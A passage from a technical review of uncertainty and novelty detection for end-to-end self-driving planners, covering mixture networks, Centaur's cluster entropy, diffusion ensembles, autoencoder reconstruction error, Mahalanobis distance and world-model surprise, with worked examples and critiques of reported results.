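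The first part is the average variance of the curves. The second, which Choi and colleagues call the explained variance, is the spread of the curves' centres. The formula looks like the one for an ensemble, with curves in place of networks, and they interpret the second part as epistemic uncertainty. But the explained variance can be large even when the network lacks no data. If a network has learned a fork perfectly and returns two curves of variance 1, at 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right, each with a weight of one half, the explained variance is 100. If several networks agreed on this mixture, the ensemble formula would count the whole variance of 101 as aleatoric.

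The same ambiguity appeared in their experiments on an artificial function of two inputs. In one version they removed all training data from a quarter of the input space. In another they mixed data from the function and its negative, so that an input could have two correct answers. The explained variance was high in both. The average variance of the curves was high where data were missing and low where there were two exact answers, but noisy data also raised it. Drivers at a real junction choose different roads and also steer somewhat differently into the same road, so an ordinary junction could raise both measures, as missing data did in the artificial example.

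Choi and colleagues then simulated a car among vehicles recorded on US Highway 101. Its network had learned an aggressive driving style and received only the distances to the nearest cars and its position in the lane. When the explained variance passed a hand-tuned threshold, a cautious rule-based controller took over. The network alone collided in 7.55% of runs, and the combination in none. The cautious controller alone also had no collisions, but it took 18.5 seconds to cover the stretch instead of 15.8. The percentages are consistent with as few as 53 runs, four of them with a collision. Because the network received no camera images, the test could include unusual arrangements of cars but no unfamiliar roads or weather.

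*Marginally Calibrated Response Distributions for End-to-End Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2021) uses comma2k19, a dataset with 33 hours of highway driving in California, to test whether predicted probabilities match what drivers do. It distinguishes two kinds of calibration. Marginal calibration means that the average of all the predicted distributions equals the distribution of steering angles actually driven. Probabilistic calibration means that the true angle falls below the predicted 10% point in 10% of images, and likewise for every other percentage. A model that ignores the image and always predicts the overall distribution of steering angles satisfies both conditions, but its variance is the same in every scene and so cannot serve as a warning.

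Their own method adds a Bayesian last layer to PilotNet and enforces marginal calibration on the training data. It also matched the actual distribution best on new images, while a mixture density network with 50 curves and Monte Carlo dropout with 1,000 passes matched it poorly. But the mixture network's variance correlated best with the size of the steering errors. The variance from dropout, and from one of the two versions of the calibrated model, was almost unrelated to the errors.

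Hoffmann and Klein also show two images. In one, the road divided, and the calibrated models gave some probability to the second route, while the mixture network and dropout predicted essentially only one route. In the other, which had a lane pattern missing from the training data, all the methods returned broad distributions. This is desirable, but one image is not enough to tell how many familiar scenes received equally broad distributions.

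### Entropy over thousands of trajectories

Hydra-MDP, the planner that won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, works with a fixed set of 8,192 trajectories. For each one it predicts the five components of the PDMS and combines them into a score. The car follows the trajectory with the highest score. If one divides every score by the total, the results add up to 1 and have an entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is 0 if one trajectory has the entire share, and ln n if n trajectories have equal shares.

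The set contains many nearly identical paths, which distorts the entropy. Suppose that on an empty straight road, 600 almost indistinguishable straight paths share the probability equally. The entropy is ln 600, or 6.4. At a difficult junction, ten paths to the left and ten to the right might share it equally, which gives ln 20, or 3.0. The entropy is about twice as high on the easy road only because the set contains more paths that go straight.

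*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups the trajectories by direction. It first draws 100 candidates, favouring those with a high average PDMS, and then picks five reference paths from these. "Sharp left" and "sharp right" end farthest to each side, "slight left" and "slight right" end closest to half as far out, and "forward" has the smallest sideways offset. *Centaur* assigns each candidate to the nearest reference path, adds up the predicted scores in each group, and divides each sum by the total for all groups. Cluster Entropy is the entropy of these five shares, and its maximum is ln 5, or 1.61.

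Here are three invented examples:

| Predicted scores | Sharp left | Slight left | Forward | Slight right | Sharp right | Cluster Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Divided | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| All 100 candidates equal | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

In the first row, the forward group contributes 0.06, the two slight turns 0.16 and the two sharp turns 0.09, for a total of 0.31. Sima and colleagues set the alarm at 0.8, about half the maximum, so only the divided scores would trigger it.

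The third row shows a remaining weakness. All 100 candidates have the same score, so the planner has no basis for choosing among them, yet the entropy stays just below the threshold. This happens because 80 of the candidates go forward and the method adds up the scores in each group, which gives the forward group 80% of the total. Averaging within each group would have given the maximum entropy of 1.61. Grouping by direction can also hide uncertainty about speed, since braking and continuing straight may both count as forward.

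### What the alarms caught

Sima and colleagues tested the alarm on the NAVSIM test set and counted a scene as a failure if Hydra-MDP's trajectory had a PDMS of 0, which happened in 15.6% of scenes. Cluster Entropy flagged 62.8% of the failures and classified 73.6% of all scenes correctly. An alarm that never went off would have classified 84.4% of scenes correctly but flagged none of the failures.

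The number of false alarms is more informative and can be calculated from the published percentages. In 1,000 scenes there would be 156 failures. Cluster Entropy would flag 98 of them, miss 58 and raise 206 false alarms. About one alarm in three would be correct, twice the rate expected from flagging scenes at random. The signal therefore gives some information about failures, but a driver who had to take over at every alarm would usually do so unnecessarily.

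Grouping by direction made little difference here. Plain entropy over the same 100 candidates flagged 61.7% of failures, with an accuracy of 70.4%. Sima and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for both measures, even though the entropy of 100 candidates can reach 4.6. A better threshold might have changed the comparison.

Even the highest values of a related measure, which groups trajectories by their predicted scores instead of their direction, usually did not indicate failure. The paper gives results at five thresholds between 0.2 and 1.4, and at each one, between 25 and 32% of the alarms were correct. The strictest threshold flagged only 11% of the failures, and two out of three of its alarms were false.

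Evidential regression did worse. Sima and colleagues added it to TransFuser, a planner that outputs a single trajectory. At all five thresholds it did worse than random flagging, because it flagged a smaller share of the failures than of the other scenes. At the lowest threshold, it flagged 47% of the failures and 69% of the other scenes.

The researchers also used the alarms to control the car. They selected the 20 trajectories with the highest average PDMS as fallbacks, and when the uncertainty was above the threshold, the software replaced the planned trajectory with the nearest fallback. The PDMS fell from 90.3 to between 63.1 and 65.9, depending on the uncertainty measure. Collisions and departures from the road became rarer, but the progress score fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13 because the car hardly moved.

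That fall is hard to reconcile with the detection results. If Cluster Entropy flagged about 30% of the scenes, the car should have driven normally in the other 70%, and average progress could not have dropped below 50. Either the software replaced far more trajectories in this test, or the averages do not cover all the scenes. Either way, the result mainly reflects a very cautious set of fallback trajectories, and a milder response to the same alarms might have reduced progress much less.

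### Training the planner to be more certain

Centaur's main purpose is to change the planner while the car is driving. The software computes the gradient of the Cluster Entropy with respect to the network's weights for each of the last four images, averages the gradients, and adjusts the weights by one small step to lower the entropy. Only the part of the network that scores trajectories changes. The updated network then plans the next trajectory.

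This raised Hydra-MDP's PDMS from 90.3 to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. The score for keeping a safe time margin rose from 93.9 to 98.0, while progress fell slightly. Lowering the plain entropy of the 100 candidates instead gave 91.8, so much of the gain did not depend on the five directions. On the official leaderboard, where Sima and colleagues averaged over three training runs, Centaur scored 92.10 with a standard deviation of 0.33. The version that groups trajectories by their predicted scores reached 91.87, which is within one standard deviation of that result. The extra calculations for this second version raised the time per plan from 244 to about 312 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, although a separate processor could do part of the work in parallel.

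A lower entropy does not supply missing knowledge. The update uses no human trajectory and no information about which path would have been safe. With only two directions, which have shares p and 1 − p, the entropy changes with p at the rate

dH/dp = ln((1 − p) / p)

This is negative whenever p is above one half, so lowering the entropy increases the larger share. If left has 0.6 and right has 0.4, the update raises left's share even if left leads into oncoming traffic.

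Updating the network to lower the entropy can still help when its predictions are inconsistent. Sima and colleagues show a roundabout where Hydra-MDP's best-scoring trajectory led slightly left, against the traffic, although the other trajectories in its group had low scores. The update shifted the choice to the right and avoided a collision. It could do so because the network already gave the neighbouring paths low scores. If the training data had contained no roundabouts, all the paths to the left might have scored well, and the update would have reinforced the error. Anyone using the entropy to find gaps in the training data would also have to record it before the update, because the update lowers it whether or not the network has learned anything about the scene.

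The same paper introduces navsafe, a set of 229 difficult scenes drawn from the 12,146 in the NAVSIM test set. The researchers sorted the scenes by how well Hydra-MDP handled them. Annotators then assigned scenes to ten categories, based partly on a US government list of situations that precede crashes. The categories include roundabouts, exit ramps, unprotected left turns, bad weather and areas without lanes. Hydra-MDP scored 56.5 on this set, Centaur 74.1 and the human drivers 94.7.

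The researchers used Hydra-MDP's own results to select the scenes, which partly explains its low score and means that almost any change to the planner could be expected to help. Several categories also contain very few scenes. The gain on roundabouts, from 32.6 to 76.5, comes from seven scenes. In the eleven scenes that required the car to yield, for example to pedestrians, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3. Most of the categories are edge cases in the sense of being hard for a planner. Exit ramps and yellow lights are common on real roads, and the researchers did not base the selection on how often each category occurs in the training data.

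### 128 trajectories from one image

Diffusion planners can generate many trajectories by starting from different random numbers, instead of using a fixed list. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) describes EnDfuser, a planner that generates 128 trajectories for every frame of camera and laser-scanner (LiDAR) data. The "ensemble" in the title refers to these trajectories, which all come from the same network. On a graphics processor, generating all 128 takes hardly longer than generating one. EnDfuser ran at 29 frames a second, compared with 33 for TransFuser++, which it builds on.

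Each trajectory covers two seconds. The software calculates the speed each one requires over its first second and uses the variance of the 128 speeds as the uncertainty score. The score leaves out steering, partly because the test routes give the car frequent target points, so the main decision left is usually how fast to drive. The car follows a randomly chosen trajectory. Wintel and colleagues added a simple rule that makes the car brake if the variance exceeds a threshold, and a threshold of 0.4 gave the best results. If half the trajectories stop and the other half continue at 1.3 metres per second, the variance is about 0.42, just enough to trigger braking.

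The researchers tested the rule in the CARLA simulator on two benchmarks. LAV uses two towns absent from the training data, while Longest6 uses the training towns but has heavier traffic. Both use a driving score like Bench2Drive's. The researchers trained each version three times and evaluated each trained network nine times.

| Benchmark | Rule | Driving score (± standard deviation) | Vehicle collisions per km | Route completion |
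|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | none | 76.4 ± 5 | 0.37 | 98.7% |
| LAV | brake above 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4 | 0.32 | 98.9% |
| Longest6 | none | 62.6 ± 6 | 1.10 | 91.8% |
| Longest6 | brake above 0.4 | 61.9 ± 6 | 1.02 | 90.1% |

The gain of 1.7 points on LAV is well within the spread between runs. Even if all 27 evaluations were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points, and with only three trained networks the uncertainty is probably larger. The planner also reached 78.1 without any braking rule when it refined its trajectories in four steps instead of two. Driving 1 km/h slower throughout gave a similar gain, though more routes ran out of time. On Longest6, the rule slightly reduced collisions, but the car completed less of each route and the overall score fell.

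It is unclear how often the rule took effect. Wintel and colleagues report that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of the roughly 700,000 frames in a Longest6 evaluation, or fewer than seven frames. If this is correct, the differences on that benchmark are almost certainly due to chance. If they meant a fraction of 0.001 rather than a percentage, the number could be as high as 700.

The researchers' inspection of the 100 most uncertain moments in one Longest6 evaluation is more interesting for finding underrepresented situations. Other road users were involved in 83 of these moments, and in 36 of those 83 the car was in a highly dynamic interaction, changing lanes or crossing a junction. The remaining 17 of the 100 had no visible cause. A map of the uncertainty scores also showed clusters around junctions and bends. The researchers did not inspect a random sample of moments for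 comparison, and many ordinary moments in heavy traffic also involve other vehicles, so the 83 may overstate the connection between uncertainty and other road users.

Seven of the 100 most uncertain moments included a collision, and nine more included other unsafe behaviour. The 36 routes average about 1.5 kilometres, so at 1.1 collisions per kilometre an evaluation should include about 55 collisions with vehicles. The 100 moments probably included only about one in eight of them.

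These observations fit the view that spread within one planner marks decisions with several reasonable options, whether the situation is common or rare. A driver waiting to cross a busy junction may go now or in three seconds, and a planner trained on thousands of such junctions should produce both kinds of trajectory. Wintel and colleagues attribute at least part of the spread to this kind of aleatoric uncertainty and state that variance alone cannot separate it from epistemic uncertainty. Some frames were visibly unfamiliar, such as those just after a collision, since the training data contained no collisions, but a person had to look at the images to recognise this.

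The planner's limited route information also caused spread. The network always received the next target point on the route but nothing beyond it. When a trajectory extended past that point, the predictions fanned out sideways because the car could have gone in several directions. This did not affect the speed score, which uses only the first part of each trajectory. Including the later part could have caused alarms on familiar roads.

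The opposite error occurred in one recorded failure, in which EnDfuser changed lanes during a right turn and hit a vehicle to its right. The uncertainty score did not rise because the trajectories barely differed. Wintel and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such situations or covered them one-sidedly. If they are right, the network had learned to produce nearly the same trajectory all 128 times, so searching the recordings for high variance would have missed this gap in the training data.

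### Uncertainty about the road itself

Some planners estimate uncertainty before they choose a path. Many end-to-end systems draw a map of lane lines and road edges from the camera images, and later parts of the network treat this map as correct. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *UncAD*, add an uncertainty b to each predicted coordinate μ of every map point. Training minimises

log(2b) + |p − μ| / b

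where p is the true coordinate. The best value of b is the average error in similar scenes, so it should be large where rain or distance makes a road edge hard to locate. The planner receives these values and rejects trajectories that pass through places where the road edge might be.

On recorded drives from nuScenes, this lowered the collision rate of VAD, an existing planner, from 0.23% to 0.17%. The share of planned moments in which part of the car was off the drivable area fell from 1.39% to 0.80%. But the collision rate in the first second rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, and the test was only open-loop.

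The SUPER-AD planner of Ryu and colleagues divides the area around the car into small cells and estimates the probability p that each one is drivable. It then calculates

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

where H is the entropy of "drivable or not" in bits. A cell with p = 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 and a score of only 0.71. The lowest score along a trajectory determines how likely the planner is to choose it. On difficult NAVSIM scenes, including those in navsafe, adding this uncertainty raised the EPDMS from 66.6 to 69.2, while human drivers reached 89.7.

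In both methods the uncertainty estimates, like the map, come from a network trained on labelled scenes. If those scenes did not include a certain kind of verge, the network may still label that verge as drivable with a probability of 0.99. The cell's score would then be 0.95, and the planner would treat the verge almost like asphalt.

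## Unfamiliar inputs: reconstruction, density and distance

A detector can also ignore the planned action and check whether the camera image resembles the training images, much as Keller and colleagues' kernel score did for robot arms. This looks like a more direct way to find underrepresented situations, but resemblance is hard to define. Nearly every pixel changes when the same street is photographed at dusk instead of noon, while very few change when a child steps out between parked cars.

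### A network that steers and reconstructs the image

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and reconstructs the image from the code. The code is too short to describe every possible image, so training adapts it to the images in the training data. The autoencoder should therefore reconstruct other kinds of images poorly. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, built a network that uses the same code to reconstruct the image and to steer.

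The network receives one camera image of 66 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 39,600 numbers, and reduces it to 25 code variables. For each variable, the first half of the network (the encoder) outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a bell curve. The software draws a random value from each curve, and the second half (the decoder) turns these values back into an image. This random draw makes the autoencoder "variational". Training forces one variable to match the curvature of the path that the human driver took, so the car can steer by it. The other 24 have no assigned meaning. The researchers changed one variable at a time and saw in the decoded images that some of the variables controlled lane markings, nearby vehicles or snow.

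Training minimises a sum of three losses:

0.033 · L_steer + 0.1 · L_image + 0.001 · L_code

L_steer is the average squared error in the curvature, and L_image is the average absolute difference between the original and the reconstructed pixels. The third loss is

L_code = ½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

It is zero when every code variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it keeps the codes of all the training images in the same region.

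To score a new image, the software draws 20 codes and decodes each one. For every pixel p, it calculates the mean mₚ and the standard deviation sₚ of the 20 reconstructions and compares them with the real value xₚ:

D = average over all pixels of |xₚ − mₚ| / sₚ

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and its reconstructions average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the pixel adds 3 to the score. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the same error adds 1. Dividing by the standard deviation is meant to reduce the weight of errors where the decoder's output is always imprecise. But if a strange image makes the reconstructions vary a lot, the division also lowers that image's score, even though the detector should flag it.

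Amini and colleagues drove a Toyota Prius around Boston for about four hours and kept a quarter of the recordings for testing. They trained the network on daytime images and set the alarm threshold so that 5% of those images exceeded it. The alarm then flagged 97% of images taken at night and every image from a camera malfunction that distorted the colours. Night images are so much darker that average brightness alone might have separated them nearly as well. A false alarm rate of 5% is also high for a car, since at 30 images a second it means 90 false alarms a minute. The rate could be even higher on new daytime roads, because the researchers set the threshold on the training images.

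Adding the reconstruction made steering somewhat less accurate, with a steering loss of about 4.4 on new images, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary steering network of nearly the same design. It also provided a second uncertainty signal, the spread of the steering variable, which averaged 0.017 for the worst steering predictions and 0.00093 for the best. This signal rose on sharp turns, which were scarce in the data. However, the researchers point out that the camera often captures less than 10 metres of road in a sharp turn and closer to 100 on a straight one, so the signal mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty.

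### Training more often on rare codes

The same codes can show which recorded images are unusual. Before each pass through the training data, the software encodes all the images and makes a histogram of each code variable. It then keeps an image with a probability proportional to

∏ 1 / (Qᵢ(zᵢ) + α)

Here Qᵢ(zᵢ) is the share of training images whose i-th code variable has a similar value, and a smaller α gives rare values more relative weight. Suppose one variable separates straight roads, which make up 90% of the images, from bends, which make up 10%. If α is 0.01, straight roads get a weight of 1.1 and bends get 9.1, so bends make up 48% of the images that remain. If α is 1, bends make up only 16%.

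Earlier developers had picked out turns by hand and repeated them. This method needs no labels and also works for conditions such as weather. Amini and colleagues kept half the images in each pass, and the training loss reached 20 after roughly half as many steps as before. They calculated this loss over the original mix of images, so it shows faster learning overall but not how much the steering improved in rare scenes.

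Separate histograms also cannot reveal a rare combination. Imagine that half the images show snow and half show bends, but only one in a hundred shows a snowy bend. Each value has a 50% share in its histogram, so every image gets the same weight and snowy bends still make up 1% after reweighting. Amini and colleagues chose separate histograms because a joint histogram over 25 variables would have far more cells than they had images.

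### What pixel errors measure

The average error over an image depends mostly on what covers many pixels. A distant child might cover 40 of the 13,200 pixels in Amini and colleagues' images. If the decoder makes the maximum error of 1 on each of those 40 pixels, the average error rises by only 0.003. A change in the light that shifts every pixel by 0.05 raises it by 0.05, over 16 times as much.

Texture has a similar effect. Amini and colleagues coloured the pixels whose reconstructions varied most, which lay around other vehicles, along the horizon and on snow beside the road. They explain that 25 variables cannot encode such details. A hedge or a gravel verge may therefore produce large errors even if it appears often in the training data. Later reconstruction-based monitors, such as SelfOracle, start from the same kind of error.

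Estimating the probability of the image instead might avoid these problems, but this approach can fail completely. A generative model learns a probability density over images, which should be high for images like its training data and low for unfamiliar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported the failure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a model that allows an exact calculation of the density, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that the model had never seen.

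The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. The new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. In effect, the model assigned a typical house-number image a likelihood 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, the kind of image it was trained on. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits (1.833) than to new pictures of clothing (2.958). Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with variational autoencoders and with PixelCNN, a third type of model. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

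Part of the explanation is that when an image consists of thousands of numbers, the images with the highest density can be extremely rare. Suppose that an image has 1,000 brightness values, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The image with the highest density is uniform grey, with the value 0 everywhere. Its density is about e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical image, because the squared values of a typical image add up to about 1,000 and the exponent in the density formula is minus half that sum. Yet almost no image drawn from this distribution looks even roughly uniform. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the gap in a simplified version of Glow largely to the means and variances of the two datasets. By the same reasoning, a smooth, low-contrast view of a road in fog could get a higher likelihood than a busy street from the training data.

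Researchers have tried to correct for this by comparing two likelihoods, one from a model of normal images and one from a model of deliberately degraded images. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) shows how much such a correction can depend on brightness. The paper trained detectors on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the same house-number images at nine brightness levels. One version of the likelihood comparison had an AUROC of 0.995 on very dark images, 0.947 at normal brightness and 0.312 on very bright ones, which is worse than guessing. With a different kind of degradation, the pattern reversed, and the AUROC on very dark images was 0.296.

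A detector that reacts to lighting can still be useful if the planner does too. *The Constant Eye* (2026) changed the appearance of driving scenes while keeping their geometry constant, and found that standard end-to-end planners were highly fragile to such changes. For these planners, unfamiliar lighting counts as an underrepresented condition. But someone searching recordings for new traffic situations would have to look through many scenes that the detector flagged only for their lighting.

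### Distance between scenes

Most recent detectors compare features, the numbers a network calculates in its internal layers, instead of pixels. Two pictures of the same kind of junction should have similar features even if the light differs. The simplest score is the distance from a new scene to its nearest neighbour among the training scenes, or to its tenth nearest, which depends less on a single odd example. Each new scene has to be compared with stored training scenes, and *ReMaD* (2026) notes that this can take a lot of computation for large datasets. A thousand hours of driving at ten images a second would give 36 million scenes to search.

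The Mahalanobis distance summarises all the training scenes by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose two features, the speed of the traffic and the gap to the car ahead, are each scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9 because drivers leave larger gaps at higher speeds. A scene at (2, 2) has fast traffic and a large gap, and a scene at (2, −2) has equally fast traffic but a very small gap. Both are 2.8 from the mean in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. Separate histograms would miss the second scene because neither its speed nor its gap is extraordinary, but the Mahalanobis distance detects the unusual combination because it uses the covariance matrix.

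Measuring Mahalanobis distance from a single mean suits data that form one cluster. If the training data contain equal numbers of city streets around −5 and motorways around +5 on some feature, a new kind of road at 0 has a distance of zero, although its nearest neighbour is almost 5 away. For image classifiers, researchers solve this by measuring the distance to the nearest class centre. A planner has no classes, so researchers often fit a mixture of many bell curves to its features and use the negative logarithm of the mixture's density as the score.

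Real networks have hundreds of features, so their covariance matrices are large. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) applied the Mahalanobis distance to a robot that scoops rice, using 1,056 features from its cameras and its position. A matrix for that many features has over half a million different entries to estimate. The Mahalanobis distance also suits features that roughly follow a bell curve, and many don't. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the detector's quality varied greatly between image classifiers, and linked this to large differences in the length of the feature vectors. Scaling every vector to the same length consistently improved detection across 44 models.

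Planning adds a difficulty of its own. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *REDOUBT*, argue that because one traffic scene allows many good trajectories, a planner's features do not form the clear groups on which distance methods rely. Their planners receive the positions of road users and a map instead of camera images. They trained a flow-matching network to estimate the density p of the planner's internal description of a scene, and then combined it with the planner's confidence C in its candidate trajectories:

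familiarity = λ · log p + (1 − λ) · C

They report that this detected unfamiliar scenes better than earlier methods on nuPlan, a large dataset of real driving. But the formula no longer measures only the input, so if a planner is wrongly confident in a scene unlike anything in its training data, C makes the scene look more familiar.

### Tests on street images and on a planner

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) took features from large networks that other teams had pretrained on huge and varied image collections. The best one was Grounding DINO, a network built to find objects described in words. The researchers used a normalising flow, the same type of model as Glow, to model the density of its features on Cityscapes, a dataset of German and other European streets. The table compares the flow's AUROC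 with that of a nearest-neighbour detector that used features from a smaller network trained on Cityscapes.

| Unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbour, smaller network | Density, Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Objects inserted by software | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Dense artificial fog | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Artificial rain on the lens | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Both the features and the density model contributed to the improvement. Using average similarity to the training images instead of the flow, with the same Grounding DINO features, scored only 0.60 on the inserted objects. The same flow scored 0.91 with features from a network of the same design pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection.

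Density over features detected dense fog, which density over pixels might miss, but it had more trouble with subtle changes. Keser and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. It accepted no images with dense fog, but it accepted 36% of those with light fog and 35% of real images taken in rain without drops on the lens. The images of real obstacles come from a separate dataset, so the detector may have responded partly to differences between the recordings rather than to the obstacles. Inserting objects into Cityscapes images avoids that problem, although the editing may leave traces that a detector can pick up.

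The researchers also tested whether unfamiliar images caused more errors, using networks that label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They trained the networks on Cityscapes and tested them on street scenes from India. One network's standard overlap score was 43.6% on all the Indian images and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. Familiarity therefore predicted accuracy, but a car would have to reject three quarters of the images to gain about six points. The detector had also separated Indian from European streets almost perfectly, so an alarm with the threshold above would sound nearly all the time in India. This would correctly indicate that India is missing from the dataset, but would not identify the most difficult Indian scenes.

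None of these tests involved a planner, but Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested feature density on VAD, the end-to-end planner that *UncAD* modified. They took features from the front camera and from VAD's internal bird's-eye view, reduced each set to at most 128 numbers, and fitted a mixture of 32 to 64 bell curves to the nuScenes training scenes. They counted a plan as a failure if it averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds or caused a collision that the human had avoided. By this measure, VAD failed in 1,606 of the 5,119 test scenes.

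The AUROC was 0.500 for the camera features and 0.526 for the bird's-eye view, so unfamiliarity was practically useless for predicting these failures. The same method did better on LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from camera images, where it detected inaccurate maps with an AUROC of 0.636 to 0.729, depending on the features.

The VAD result does not prove that feature density would miss a situation absent from the training data. The training and test scenes both came from nuScenes, so there were probably few such situations to find. Most of the failures may also have had little to do with unfamiliar surroundings. Three seconds ahead, 79% of the plans were more than a metre too far forward or back along the path, and only about a third were that far off to the side. A car that pulls away from a traffic light a second later than the human did can count as a failure on an ordinary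 street. Advani and colleagues also averaged each feature over the whole image or bird's-eye view, so a small unusual object would hardly have changed the average. The best features on LaneSegNet kept the four quarters of the bird's-eye view separate.

For comparison, Advani and colleagues trained small classifiers on examples of VAD's failures. A classifier given VAD's internal planning features reached an AUROC of 0.844, while one given only the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned trajectory reached 0.900. Adding the internal features to the second classifier lowered its AUROC to 0.890, so they supplied no measurable extra information. But these classifiers learn which known circumstances accompany failure. When they defined failure as a wrong final heading, the navigation command alone reached 0.795, because headings go wrong more often in turns. Among sharp turns,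 every classifier performed close to chance. A developer looking for situations missing from the data therefore cannot simply replace novelty with a failure classifier, even though the classifier scores better.

### Surprise in driving world models

A world model predicts what the car will observe next from its observations so far and its actions. Once the next observation arrives, the software can compare it with the prediction and measure the error. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) traces the use of this error for detecting a changed environment to a method that Silva and colleagues proposed in 2006.

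Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, used DreamerV3, a world model that summarises each moment in an internal state z. From the history h, it predicts a distribution p(z | h) for the next state. When the new sensor data x arrive, it calculates an updated distribution q(z | h, x). The surprise is the KL divergence between the two:

surprise = Σ q(z) · ln(q(z) / p(z))

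Suppose the forecast gives a 90% chance that the car ahead will keep going and a 10% chance that it will brake. If the next image clearly shows it still going, the surprise is ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. If it clearly shows the car braking, the surprise is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3. Surprise can be this high even if the forecast was perfectly calibrated and the training data contains ten thousand cars that braked like this one, so it includes aleatoric uncertainty. *EditWM* (2026) uses another car cutting in, an everyday event on a motorway, as an example of a change that a normal forecast leaves unexplained.

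In a mathematical proof, *AdaWM* (2025) splits a world model's prediction error into two parts. One comes from the difference between the training task and the new task, and the other is the error the model makes even on its training task. Only the first would indicate missing data, but during a drive the software observes only the total.

In the CARLA simulator, Zollicoffer and colleagues added noise, glare, blocked views, delays and other faults to the sensor data, and surprise grew with the strength of the noise. To control the car, their software then looked for the combination of sensors with the lowest surprise and ignored the rest. When up to five sensors failed and at least one stayed intact, the driving policy lost less performance with this selection than without it.

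These experiments involved broken sensors but no new traffic situations, which may call for the opposite response. If a camera shows a horse galloping along the motorway and the other sensors barely register it, the combination of sensors with the lowest surprise leaves out the camera. In the version for cars with a single sensor, the software can reject a strange image and continue with the model's forecast, which would not contain the horse. A high surprise score alone cannot distinguish noise from information, and the researchers recognise that a system cannot know for certain which is which.

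A situation can also be new without being surprising from one moment to the next. A car stopped behind an overturned lorry keeps receiving nearly the same image, so even a model that has never seen an overturned lorry can predict the next image by repeating the last one. Its prediction error should peak when the lorry first comes into view and then fall, although the car still has to find a way around it. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) addresses a related weakness in detecting accidents that involve the car itself. Its detector forecasts the next video frame, and the forecasts go badly wrong when the car swerves or another vehicle hits it. For accidents that unfold slowly, the detector adds a second network that reconstructs the video.

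### Familiar objects in a new relation

Lorries, roads and lane markings are all common, but a lorry driving towards the car in the car's own lane is rare. Whether a detector can recognise this situation as unusual depends on how it computes its features. Averaging features over the whole image discards their positions, so the lorry can produce nearly the same average in the wrong lane as in its proper one. Some information about arrangement survives, because the layers that compute the features combine neighbouring parts of the image, but pretraining a network to name objects does little to make it represent which lane a lorry is in. Developers who use distances between these features to choose varied training data face the same problem.

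Better features would help with the lorry, but not when two cases share the same scene and differ only in whether the driving is appropriate. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) collected 112 pairs of such cases, 42 of them based on documented incidents. Each pair combines an unusual scene with appropriate driving in one case and inappropriate driving in the other. Any score that depends only on the scene is the same for both, so it cannot distinguish the good driving from the bad.

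Their own monitor gives a vision-language model a video that stops 2.5 seconds before the outcome and prompts it to name the action the scene requires. It then compares the answer with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, it detected 77% of the inappropriate actions and wrongly flagged 12% of the appropriate ones. A model that judged the whole video in a single step detected 54% and wrongly flagged 7%. The two-step monitor needs the car's actual movement, so as tested it is better suited to searching recordings than to warning a driver in time.

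## Situations left out of training: what was flagged and what was missed

Experimenters can also create a gap in the training data on purpose. They might remove every roundabout from the recordings, train a planner on the rest and then test it at a roundabout. If the planner's uncertainty doesn't rise there, the signal has missed the gap. Most of the tests described so far could not reveal such a miss, because nobody knew exactly what the training data lacked.

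### Planning for the most pessimistic network

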